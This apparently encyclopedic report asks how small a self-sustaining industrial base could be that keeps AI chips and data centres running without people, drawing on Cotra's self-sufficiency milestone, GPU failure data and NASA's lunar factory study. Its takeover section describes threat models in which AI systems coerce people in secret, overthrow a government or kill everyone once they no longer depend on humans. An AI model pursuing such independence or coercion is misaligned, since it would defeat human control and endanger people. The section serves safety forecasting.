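# The smallest industrial base that could keep AI computers running without people

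## What a self-sustaining industrial base is

A self-sustaining industrial base is a set of mines, refineries, power plants, factories and machines that can make everything it needs to keep working, including replacements for its own equipment. The only thing like it today is the world economy as a whole, which depends on people to drive trucks, clear jammed machines, change bearings and decide what to order. Engineers have long asked how small such a base could be and whether machines alone could run it, at first when considering factories on the Moon and machines that copy themselves. The same problem arises for artificial intelligence because a large AI model is a file of numbers that can only run on hardware, typically a data centre full of specialised chips. Those chips fail after some years, and they stop immediately if they lose power.

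### From one chip back to the mine

An accelerator, a chip built for AI computation, is a piece of silicon a few centimetres across, with memory chips beside it in the same package. The package sits on a circuit board in a server, along with ordinary processors, network cards, voltage converters and cooling fans or pumps. Most of these parts come from different factories. A data centre holds thousands of servers, as well as transformers, switchgear, chillers, batteries and many kilometres of copper and optical fibre. A large transformer alone contains copper windings, a core of special steel and tonnes of insulating oil. The data centre also needs a power supply, perhaps a gas-fired plant or a field of solar panels.

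The chips come from a factory called a fab. It starts with wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, and builds circuits on them by repeating a cycle many times. In each cycle, the fab lays down a film, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it, etches part of the film away, then cleans and measures the wafer. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps and several months. Nearly every step in the cycle uses a different type of machine. The lithography scanner, which projects the pattern, has extremely smooth lenses or mirrors, a light source and a stage that positions the wafer to within nanometres. Other factories shape the scanner's parts with machine tools (lathes, mills and grinders), which are themselves made with machine tools.

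The supply chain starts with raw materials. A furnace uses carbon and a great deal of electricity to turn quartz rock into crude silicon. A chemical plant purifies the silicon, and another plant melts it in a crucible made of rarer, purer quartz and draws it out as a single crystal, which can be sawn into wafers. Copper, aluminium, tungsten and dozens of other elements have their own mines and refineries.

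Tracing a chip's supply chain back through the fab to the mine leads to the fab again, because the equipment along the way needs chips. The mine's haul trucks, pumps and crushers have electronic engine controllers. Computers control refineries, power stations and machine tools. A lithography scanner uses many chips to read its sensors, steer its stage and time its light source. Steel and electricity form similar loops, since a steelworks is made largely of steel and a solar-panel factory runs on electricity.

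A self-sustaining base must make more than accelerators, because its machines also need chips. The chips in a scanner or a truck are mostly microcontrollers, power transistors, sensors and memory, and chipmakers produce many of these on older process nodes (generations of chip manufacturing). A base whose only fab made accelerators would eventually run out of motor controllers. The machines would probably need few chips relative to a fab's output, but they would need many different kinds. This loop, in which chips run the machines that make chips, doesn't make a base impossible. Engineers built the first chip-making machines without any chips in them, and each generation of equipment helped to make the next. But a base that loses one link in the loop may be unable to replace it without outside help.

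### Running, replacing and growing

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI. She wanted something less open to dispute than "artificial general intelligence", which some commentators already considered achieved. A set of AI systems and its physical infrastructure would be self-sufficient if, were all people to die suddenly, the systems "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The infrastructure consists of the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

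This definition requires AI to be deployed as well as capable. An AI able to run power stations through robots would still fall short if people had kept that work for themselves and too few robots were in place when they died. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies, fabs and their equipment suppliers to automate as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist, though she calls this an open research problem. She also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody can tell how replaceable they are.

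AI "surviving" without people can mean meeting any of three standards. The lowest is running on what exists, which means keeping the computers on with the power plants, buildings and spare parts that people left behind. That takes fuel or sunlight, cooling and a supply of robots that can swap parts, but no chip factory, or fab. Replacing what wears out is much harder, because the base must make new accelerators, transformers and pumps as fast as the old ones fail, and eventually new scanners and haul trucks as well. The highest standard is growing, which means making more than wears out, and Cotra's definition requires it. Running and replacing need different sets of factories, since a good stock of spares can put off the need for a fab for years. Cotra groups the two together as the single task of constantly fighting decay.

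Suppose an installation has 100,000 accelerators of evenly spread ages and draws 150 megawatts, and each accelerator lasts five years. With no spares and no fab, a fifth of the accelerators fail each year and none is left after five. To stay the same size, the installation needs 20,000 new accelerators a year, or about 55 a day. To double in five years, it needs 40,000 a year, along with another 150 megawatts of generating capacity, more buildings, and more of the factories that make all this.

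Cotra points out that AI systems could first grow in number by making their own software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. She expects those gains to run out, after which more copies would require more quartz, wafers and power plants. Growth over several orders of magnitude would also require new raw materials when the old ones became scarce, protection against geomagnetic storms, and ways of coping with the heat and pollution from the base's own industry.

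In a later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra names the stages in between. "Adequacy" is the point at which machines in some sector can produce anything at all with no people. Farming is heavily mechanised but still far from adequacy. Cotra reckons harvests would fall by well over 90 per cent without tractors and other machinery, but they would fall by 100 per cent without people, since the machines would stand idle. "Parity" comes when removing the AI systems would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" comes when output would rise if the people left. She applies the terms to AI research and, separately, to AI production, by which she means the whole stack of chips, fabs, fab equipment and power plants.

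A base that can make accelerators may still make too few to survive. The number it can keep in service equals its yearly output multiplied by the life of each accelerator in years. If its automated fabs made only 5,000 a year, and each lasted five years, they would support 25,000, so the installation above would shrink to a quarter of its size. It would hold steady only if 25,000 accelerators could run the mines, fabs and robots needed to make 5,000 a year. Otherwise, output would fall again and the base would shrink to nothing.

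### Closure and vitamins

Closure is the degree to which a productive system can make everything it needs to maintain or copy itself. A system with 100 per cent closure imports nothing. Most designs fall short of that and have to import a few parts or materials, which engineers call vitamins because the human body makes most of its own substances from food but has to take in vitamins ready-made. A workshop that makes every part of its machines except the electronic controllers has high closure, and the controllers are its vitamins.

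This arrangement makes sense in an ordinary economy, because a few kilograms of imported chips can keep tonnes of machinery running. Without people there would be nobody to import from, so the base would have only a finite stockpile of each vitamin. A store of 100,000 spare accelerators would keep the example installation running for five more years, if the spares did not deteriorate in storage. The vitamin that runs out first limits how long the base can run. Forty years' supply of accelerators is of little use with only six years' supply of pump seals, unless the base can learn to make the seals in the meantime. A high percentage of closure may therefore mean little, since a base could make 99 per cent of its own parts by weight and still make none of its chips.

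The boundary between the base and the rest of the economy is also hard to draw. Clara Collier raised this problem when she interviewed Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee for the *Asterisk* magazine debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Collier said that chipmaking is a well-defined process on which companies could train AI systems, but that it depends on many thousands of upstream components whose production there is less reason to automate. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would probably do most of this work. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, from one broad body of training, and she expects mining, construction and repair to follow a similar pattern. Using robots for this work would not, however, reduce the number of things the base has to make.

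### The link to AI takeover

Cotra studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and she chose her milestone partly because it bears on the worst case, in which AI systems kill everyone. An AI that did so before its industrial base could sustain itself would destroy its own supply of power and chips. The grid would probably fail long before the accelerators wore out, because no one would be there to run it, repair it or deliver fuel. The size of the smallest workable base therefore matters to the forecast. If a few automated sites were enough, the danger could come early and with little warning, whereas a base that needed most of present-day industry would take longer to automate, and the preparations would be hard to hide. Cotra suggests watching for such preparations, because an AI system attempting a takeover in the near term would try to become less dependent on people.

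This constraint applies only to an AI that intends to keep existing and judges its own needs correctly. Cotra adds a larger qualification, that AI systems could hold power firmly while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They might manipulate or coerce some people into building what they lack, perhaps in secret. She warns against delaying safety measures until a self-sufficient AI population plainly exists.

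In the debate she said that weaker milestones, such as those based on how many people a population of AI systems needs and whether those people must be experts, would probably matter more for policy. She guessed that the number today is tens of millions. She argued that once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Lee is much more doubtful about automation, but he accepted part of this. He thought an AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hoped nobody would put up with it.

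Other warnings concern events that could happen well before any closed industrial base exists. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent one of the standard methods of training AI models. According to the introduction to his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he thinks that large numbers of AI models, acting together beyond anyone's control, might try to bring down a government as soon as 2027, and that the attempt might work. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that many premises of such forecasts remain hotly contested. AI models would need a closed industrial base to outlive humanity, but not to overthrow a government.

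### When it might happen

In her January essay, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten, by early 2036. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it happens within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never does. Cotra expects it sooner because companies are already trying to automate physical and intellectual work in parallel, and because she thinks AI systems will become general enough to work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Lee thinks machines in the physical world take far longer than software to become cheap, durable and numerous. He has seen this with self-driving cars, and with delivery robots that worked well six years ago but are still not everywhere.

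Much of the gap comes from different views of robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their control software is poor, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their hands, energy efficiency and repair costs are also far from good enough. The roboticist Rodney Brooks agrees with Lee, and calls the idea that humanoids will take over manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Production figures do little yet to settle the disagreement. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that the number of humanoids is growing faster than many products did at a comparable stage, but from a tiny base, and that most buyers want them for research or marketing.

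Cotra and Lee also said what evidence would change their views. Cotra would move her date for the robot route later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, and she would expect to see machines of any kind taking over more of the steps in chip and power production. A rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would persuade Lee, even if their hands were poor. He expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and leave the rest to a person, so they would not persuade him.

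Small, partly biological machines that copy themselves would make most of the industry described above unnecessary. Cotra thinks very capable AI systems might direct laboratory work to develop such machines, and she does not think anyone can assign this a very low probability. Lee accepts that this might work but thinks it could take decades to develop.

Cotra's forecasts have shifted towards faster AI progress since January. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her two-month-old forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. In her later essay on adequacy and parity, she expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within one more. She thinks automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots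 and other machinery for it to operate.

In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. METR concluded that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, on a naive reading, the result implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. The result bears directly on the early steps of Cotra's argument, which concern research, but much less on Lee's argument, because faster research at an AI company does not by itself make robot joints last longer or open mines.

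## Deciding what the base has to keep running

Before counting factories, a designer has to decide how many accelerators the base must keep in service, how capable they are, how long they must run, and what equipment and stocks the base starts with. A claim that a base is closed means little unless its author states all four. A base that keeps 1,000 old chips running for ten years from a full warehouse needs almost no industry, while one that starts with no equipment or stocks and keeps 100,000 modern chips running forever needs nearly everything from the quartz mine to the lithography scanner factory.

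A small fleet is easier to supply, but it needs enough accelerators to run the AI that operates the mines, fabs and robots. Chips from older process nodes are easier to make but do less work per unit of electricity. Cotra's definition requires the base to last indefinitely, so it must eventually make every part that wears out. A designer planning for only ten years can ignore buildings and most power lines, which suits someone who wants to know whether AI systems could survive long enough to build the rest. The starting stock also varies, since the machines in Cotra's scenario start with every fab, warehouse and scrapyard, while a factory on the Moon would start with only what rockets had delivered.

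### The replacement rule and the example base

The rule for keeping a fleet at a constant size is:

replacements per year = accelerators in service ÷ average life in years

The rule gives a long-run average, and how closely any one year matches it depends on the ages of the chips. If a company bought its whole fleet at once and every chip wore out at exactly five years, the base would need no replacements for five years and then a full set. A fab sized for the average would have to start early and stockpile chips. If chips instead failed at random, at a steady 20 per cent a year, the average output needed would be the same, but about 37 per cent of a fleet with no replacements would still work after five years, and 14 per cent after ten.

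The example base uses round numbers so that later quantities are easy to scale. Computing speed is given in PFLOP/s (a million billion arithmetic operations a second).

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in service | 100,000 | Assumption |
| Servers | 12,500 | Assumes eight accelerators per server |
| Electric power | 150 MW | Assumes about 12 kW per server, cooling included |
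| Service life | 5 years | Assumption |
| Replacements | 20,000 a year | 100,000 ÷ 5 |
| Peak computing speed | 375,000 PFLOP/s | Assumes about 30 PFLOP/s per server |

A fleet of this size already exists. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Meta on 98,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of accelerator) in a network spread over several buildings. The 150 MW covers only the data centre, and the fabs, mines and robots need their own power. The replacement figure determines how many wafers a fab must process, and the power figure determines how many solar panels the data centre needs.

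### How long accelerators last

Five years is a guess, because companies haven't run today's accelerators for long enough to learn when they wear out. Most published failure rates come from training runs, in which thousands of accelerators work in step and a single fault can stop them all. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the high-bandwidth memory packaged with the GPUs caused 72. Even if each of those 220 faults had destroyed an accelerator, Meta would have been losing only about 9 per cent of these GPUs a year.

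Salpekar and colleagues report newer figures from a run on 32,000 GPUs. Memory had become the leading cause of interruptions, at 23 per cent, while GPU computation errors had dropped to 7 per cent after engineers fixed particular failure modes and isolated faulty machines. The run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a rate that would give the example base about 29 a day. The same paper gives a much higher rate for 100,000 GPUs, one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day.

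Only some of these interruptions involve a broken accelerator. Faults in its memory and circuits account for about a third, or half if we include every fault in devices on the PCIe bus, which connects accelerators and storage drives to the rest of the server. The lowest and highest of these figures imply that between 3 and 15 per cent of the fleet would fail each year if every such fault were fatal, but many are not. Meta, for example, traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. Assuming a five-year life, or a loss of 20 per cent a year, is therefore pessimistic for young chips, though the logs provide little evidence about old ones.

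The weak point also varies between fleets. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs over 855 days on Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. Memory there was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware, the reverse of what Meta found later. Most of Delta's GPUs were older models, which may explain part of the difference. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Nvidia's H100 goes less than a third as long between memory errors as its predecessor, the A100.

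New designs also tend to improve as operators learn their faults. After Meta added AMD accelerators to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's, the AMD accelerators' training-failure rate fell by more than half from its peak, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). A base could benefit from that learning by making one design for decades, since it would have to start again each time it changed designs.

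Power supplies and cooling rarely stop a training run. Power supplies caused three of the Llama 3 interruptions, equivalent to roughly 130 a year in the example base, and cooling caused two of the nearly 700 interruptions in the newer run. These figures probably understate the need for spare parts, because a backup fan or power supply can take over without interrupting the run. Maintenance tickets record more of these failures. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), which covers a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, 13 per cent of tickets concern the building or its environment, 41 per cent hardware and 46 per cent software. Network parts fail at a low but steady rate. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites figures from Alibaba in which 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and switches fail each month. With one link per accelerator, the example base would lose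 57 a month.

Software already handles much of the response to faults. Llama 3's operators had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days. On the Aurora supercomputer, an automated system diagnoses faults, makes some repairs in place and manages the tickets for replacing components, according to *Aurora* (2025). The base would still need robots to replace about 55 dead accelerators a day.

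The longest detailed record of GPU lifetimes comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed its 18,688 GPUs, which ran for nearly seven years and went through three rounds of rework. From 2016 many of these expensive processors failed because silver sulphide was corroding a minor component, a resistor on the circuit board, according to ORNL's summary of the research, which has the same title.

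Later estimates of GPU lifetimes based on Titan differ widely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an average life of 2.8 years from the study and assumes a failure rate of 0.3 a year. At that steady rate, only about 17 per cent of chips would survive six years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* uses the survival curves for the best-cooled part of each cabinet, where more than 95 per cent of GPUs survived three years. After six years, over 90 per cent were still working in the coolest positions and over 60 per cent in the warmest. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts first failures in 22 per cent of 19,319 Titan GPUs. The 2.8 years may be the average age of only the GPUs that failed, excluding those still working when the record ended. Early replacements complicate all of these figures, but a typical life of under three years looks too short for well-cooled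 chips.

Investors often quote three years because a chip can stop making money while it still works. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that an H100 made $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a chip's economic life ends when powering and cooling it costs more than its work earns. A base with no better chips to buy would have little reason to discard a chip that still worked. Goedecke cites Google's claim to have eight-year-old accelerators running at full use, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server. The example base would need 12,500 replacements a year if chips lasted eight years, and about 36,000 if they lasted *GATE*'s 2.8 years.

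### How large a workforce it could direct

One way to estimate how much thinking the fleet can do is to compare its computing speed with a human brain's. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, thought it more likely than not that 1 PFLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. If so, one 30 PFLOP/s server could do the work of 30 brains, and the example base could do the work of 375,000. Because the servers run around the clock, that would equal about 1.6 million people working 2,000 hours a year.

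Carlsmith's main method is to count signals between neurons. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions between neurons, and he assumes that each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, the total is 0.01 to 100 PFLOP/s, which he thinks also plausibly covers learning. Over that range, the example base could run between 3,750 and 37.5 million brain equivalents. Carlsmith gave less than a 10 per cent chance that matching a brain takes more than a million PFLOP/s, in which case the entire base couldn't run one.

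The estimate is of how much computing would be enough with the right software, which Carlsmith warns might be very hard to create. It isn't a measure of how much computing today's AI models use. It also leaves out limits on memory and the speed of moving data, which often keep a server well below its peak speed. A better figure for planning a real base would be the number of copies of a proven model that one server can run at a usable speed.

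The central estimate may still be too small. In the debate with Lee, Cotra said that sustaining an AI civilisation of reasonable size would take millions of robot bodies. If each robot needed a full brain equivalent at all times, the example base could control only 375,000 robots and would have no computing capacity left for engineering or planning. It would need more accelerators, or much smaller models for routine movements.

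The speed of each chip matters as much as the number of chips. Carlsmith puts the V100, an older Nvidia GPU, at up to 0.1 PFLOP/s. If the base could make only chips of that standard, 100,000 of them would provide 10,000 brain equivalents. Comparing this with the figures for newer chips overstates the newer chips' advantage, because their quoted speeds are for less precise arithmetic.

Training new models would take a further share. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 GPUs makes progress only 44 per cent of the time when one failure stops every GPU. Their method, which lets unaffected groups of GPUs carry on, raises this to 80 per cent. Running separate copies of a finished model avoids most of the problem, because a fault in one server stops only the copies running on it.

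### Spare chips and inherited equipment

The number of years the base can run on spares before it needs a fab is the number of spares divided by the number it uses each year. The example base would need 400,000 spare accelerators to last 20 years, or 250,000 if each accelerator lasted eight years.

A base that inherits more chips than it needs already has spares. Suppose it inherits 100,000 new accelerators but needs only 25,000 in service. It could store the other 75,000 and use 5,000 a year to replace failed ones, which would put off the first shortage for 15 years. This works only if chips age much more slowly in storage than in use. Stored chips could corrode as Titan's resistors did, though sealed storage would probably keep out the sulphur that attacks silver.

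Some spares only cover time lost to repairs. Cui and colleagues found that each GPU node (a server holding several GPUs) on Delta was available 99.5 per cent of the time, and estimated that large jobs would need 5 to 20 per cent more capacity to keep running through failures. For the example base, that means 5,000 to 20,000 extra accelerators, in addition to the stock that replaces worn-out ones. Raising availability to 99.9 per cent would cut the extra capacity to a quarter of that amount.

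The same calculation applies to everything else the base inherits, including transformers, pumps, lithography scanners and robots, which may wear out much sooner than chips. If the base has to run for only a fixed period, it never has to make an item whose spares outlast that period. If it has to run indefinitely, every stock eventually runs out, so the inherited stocks affect only the order in which the base must learn to make things. That can still matter a great deal, since a base with 20 years' worth of chips could use those years to learn to make power equipment and robots first.

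### Slower chips and smaller models

Running chips more slowly saves electricity. A chip's switching power rises with its clock rate and with the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can use a lower voltage. Cutting the clock rate by 20 per cent and the voltage by 10 per cent reduces switching power by about 35 per cent, while the chip does up to 20 per cent less work. To make up a 20 per cent loss, the example base would need 125,000 accelerators, which together would still use about a fifth less switching power. If each chip lasted five years, the base would need 25,000 replacements a year. The chips would have to last 6.25 years to keep that number at 20,000. ORNL found that Titan's GPUs failed more often where they ran hotter and worked harder, so a longer life is plausible, but nobody has published how much longer modern accelerators would last.

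If the base can run with less computing, it can switch off some accelerators and keep them as spares. It can delay planning and design, but it must always keep enough computing running for urgent tasks, such as balancing a power grid or catching a falling part.

Smaller models reduce the requirement more directly. Cotra mentions one method, distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If a model needing a tenth of the computing could do the same work, 10,000 accelerators would replace 100,000. The data centre would draw 15 MW and need 2,000 new chips a year, and a stock of 100,000 spares would last 50 years instead of five. But the fab would still need nearly every type of machine to make 2,000 chips a year.

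## Measuring how much of itself a factory can make

Even a base with few machines has to be able to make every machine it depends on, and its designer needs a way to check that it can. The theory behind such a check goes back to the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself.

### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann divided self-replication between three devices and a tape. The tape holds instructions, a constructor builds whatever they describe, a copier duplicates the tape, and a controller runs the constructor and copier in the right order. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) describes the same division in living cells, where ribosomes build proteins, the enzyme RNA polymerase copies the instructions, and DNA or RNA holds them.

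Von Neumann's self-copying machine uses its instruction tape in two ways. The constructor follows the instructions to build a new machine with a blank tape, then the copier copies the instructions onto that tape symbol by symbol without interpreting them. The tape therefore doesn't have to describe itself, which answers the old objection that a machine containing a complete description of itself would also need a description of that description, and so on forever.

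Von Neumann only sketched how a machine might copy itself using solid parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine he imagined, which has an arm and sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against instructions on a tape, and if the part is wrong, throws it back and tries again. His formal proof was for an abstract version, a grid of cells that can each take 29 states. It showed that a machine in the grid could carry out any computation and build any machine that a given set of parts allows, including itself.

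Both versions assume an unlimited supply of parts, and in the physical one the parts arrive finished. Lano's simulated machines also start with finished parts. He builds six kinds of machine from five types of block, some of which already expand on a timer or glue their neighbours together, and his simulation leaves out gravity, viscosity and rotation. A real factory would have to make the blocks. Von Neumann saw that the problem becomes trivial if the parts are complex enough. For example, a robot could "reproduce" by putting a fuse into a second robot that was complete except for the fuse.

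How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends on what it starts with. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a development programme with four increasingly difficult phases. In the first, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied subassemblies, and the copy has to build another. In the second, it also assembles other useful objects. In the third, it receives only metal bars, ingots and sheets, so it has to make its own parts and the machines that make them. In the fourth, which a base without people has to reach, it receives only soil and ore.

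### Closure accounting

Closure accounting means taking a factory apart on paper and asking whether the same factory could make every piece. The procedure that Freitas and Gilbreath set out comes down to five steps:

1. List every machine, subassembly, part, material and mineral in the factory, with quantities.
2. Check whether the factory can make each item at all (qualitative closure).
3. Check whether it can make enough of each item (quantitative closure).
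4. Check whether it can do so in the time allowed (throughput closure).
5. Fill each gap by adding machines, changing the design or allowing more time, then repeat the checks with the new machines on the list.

The checks also cover transport, inspection, storage, repair, computer control and energy. Once a design passes, the engineers go through it again to remove capacity it doesn't need.

In the example base, a fab that can make one working accelerator passes the first check. It passes the second only if it can make enough to replace the 20,000 that fail each year, as well as the chips that robots and machine tools need. The base could still fail if replacements took too long to build. If its lithography scanners lasted 20 years and a new one took 30 years to build, the base would run out of scanners even though it was able to make them.

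The fifth step can go on for a long time, because each added machine has parts of its own. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind, including those added later, adds an average of *m* new kinds to the list. If *m* is below 1, the list settles at 1,000 ÷ (1 − *m*) kinds, which is 2,000 when *m* is 0.5 and 10,000 when *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the list grows without limit. In practice *m* should fall as the list grows, since a lathe already added can make parts for many later machines.

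Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, two NASA engineers, argued in 1980 that the list of machines needed to make other machines must end. Existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, a smaller number of operations can make those parts, and a still smaller number of machines can perform those operations. The argument is sound, but it puts no useful limit on how long the list can be, because world industry is also finite.

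A self-copying factory needs closure in energy and information as well as matter. Energy closure means generating enough power, in the right form, for all the work of copying. Information closure means controlling that work without outside help. People on Earth could have supplied any missing control to a lunar factory by radio. In a base without people, the accelerators control the work, so a base that can't make chips will eventually lose control too. A closed base can still take in sunlight and ore from outside, provided it collects them itself.

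Closure accounting requires data on individual parts, but economists' existing accounts of what industries buy from one another record only money and broad categories of goods.

### NASA's lunar factory of 1980

The procedure above came from a NASA summer study of a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the study to a 1979 workshop that considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. A factory that started with 100 tons of machinery would take 6,000 years if it made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it copied itself first. The study was held the next summer and took ten weeks and about 10,000 hours of work. Its leaders had informally decided to avoid full self-replication, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted that someone look at it, and four participants formed a team. Freitas was one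 of the four and edited the study's final report, so both the report and the book come partly from an advocate. Frosch left in 1981, and NASA never funded the plan.

The team described two designs. The first was a complete factory that would build identical factories beside it, with a solar power station producing tens of gigawatts. The team worked out the second in more detail. It was a 100-ton seed that would make another 100 tons of its own components each year. The seed would take a year to unpack into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots would melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor, and mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. The other subsystems would turn the soil into elements, parts and finished machines under a roof of solar cells.

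| Subsystem | Mass (tons) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380 kW–11 MW |
| Solar roof | 22 | Supplies power |
| Paving robots | 12 | Up to 10 kW |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 | 56–76 kW |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | Up to 10 kW |
| Parts fabrication, without electronics | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 kW |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 kW |
| Navigation beacons | 1 | Not given |
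| Total | 63–146 | 0.47–11.5 MW |

The team calculated most of these figures by scaling from other plant designs, and settled on 1.7 MW as a nominal power requirement. It chose the two main figures, 100 tons and one year, as trial values. A hundred tons was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. It also lay between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tons for partly self-copying lunar factories and 433 tons for an interstellar probe, and Frosch had already used it in speeches. An engineering limit also supported a seed of about that size, because the main chemical plant couldn't shrink much below one ton without a redesign, and the seed needed two of them, at 1.25 tons each.

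The growth figures are calculated from those choices. If every 100 tons of factory makes another 100 tons a year, and the first year is spent unpacking, after ten years there are 512 factories making about 51,000 tons a year. If all the factories work together on each new one so that it can start work sooner, their number multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of doubling. After ten years, that gives 12,367 factories making 1.2 million tons a year. Neither calculation accounts for factories wearing out.

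### The materials calculation

*LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, identifies the materials a lunar manufacturing facility (LMF) would need. Industry commonly uses about 84 elements, but some are so rare in lunar soil that a factory extracting all of them would need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. The team instead listed the elements needed for structures, electronics and magnets, added the chemicals needed to extract them, then added whatever those chemicals required, and so on until nothing new appeared. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral, and 11 further chemicals. Keeping it short required substitutions. For example, sulphuric acid plants on Earth have used platinum or vanadium compounds as catalysts, but both elements are rare on the Moon, so the appendix proposes iron oxide or powdered ceramic.

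This covers qualitative closure. For quantity, the team used an extraction ratio, the number of tons of soil the factory must process to make one ton of product:

extraction ratio for an element = its share of the product ÷ (its share of the soil × the fraction recovered)

If an element makes up 1 per cent of the product and 0.1 per cent of the soil, and the plant recovers all of it, the plant needs 10 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, a ratio of 10. The total soil needed is set by the highest ratio if the plant can extract every element from the same soil, or by the sum of the ratios if it needs fresh soil for each element. If the plant processes less soil than an element requires, it gets a proportionate share of the element it needs. Closure by mass is the sum, across all elements, of each element's share of the product times the fraction of the need for that element that the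 plant meets.

The amount of soil a factory needs depends heavily on how many elements it uses. A factory that uses 84 elements in the proportions of American industrial consumption needs 2,984 tons of soil per ton of product for full closure. A list of 28 elements based on average resource use needs 1,631 tons, and the team's list of 18 needs 45. In all three cases, 2 to 14 tons of soil gives more than 90 per cent closure. Freitas and Zachary (1981) concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper than digging for it, and that a factory with no imports would need a design closely matched to its soil.

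The appendix uses a trial ratio of 40, or 4,000 tons of soil processed a year for the 100-ton seed. That would yield up to 400 tons of iron, 280 tons of aluminium and 800 tons of silicon, far more than the seed needs. Hydrogen has the smallest margin. The soil would yield only 200 kg, even if the plant recovered all of it, and the factory needs about 190 kg for water, ammonia, acids and other chemicals, which leaves 5 per cent for leaks. At the 93 per cent recovery that Freitas and Gilbreath assume in the main chapter, the plant would get 186 kg, slightly less than it needs. The remedies suggested in the appendix are using less hydrogen, processing more soil, finding richer soil, copying more slowly or importing some hydrogen.

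These calculations compare supply with rough estimates of demand. A rigorous demonstration would need the mass of each element in every structure and robot, which was beyond the study's scope, according to the appendix. The list has at least two significant omissions, although the team said it knew of none. Purifying boron for electronics requires electrically heated filaments. According to the appendix, nobody had investigated what to make them from, but they would probably weigh less than a kilogram. The factory's cutting laser needs helium, which isn't among the 18 elements, although the soil would yield enough.

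### The parts argument and the missing electronics

The team had no parts list. According to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, the appendix on making parts, compiling one would have taken tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system, and the entire summer study had only about 10,000 hours. The appendix instead assumes that a typical part weighs 0.1 kg, which gives a million parts. It then assumes 1,000 copies of each, which gives 1,000 different kinds. With 100 copies of each, there would be 10,000 kinds.

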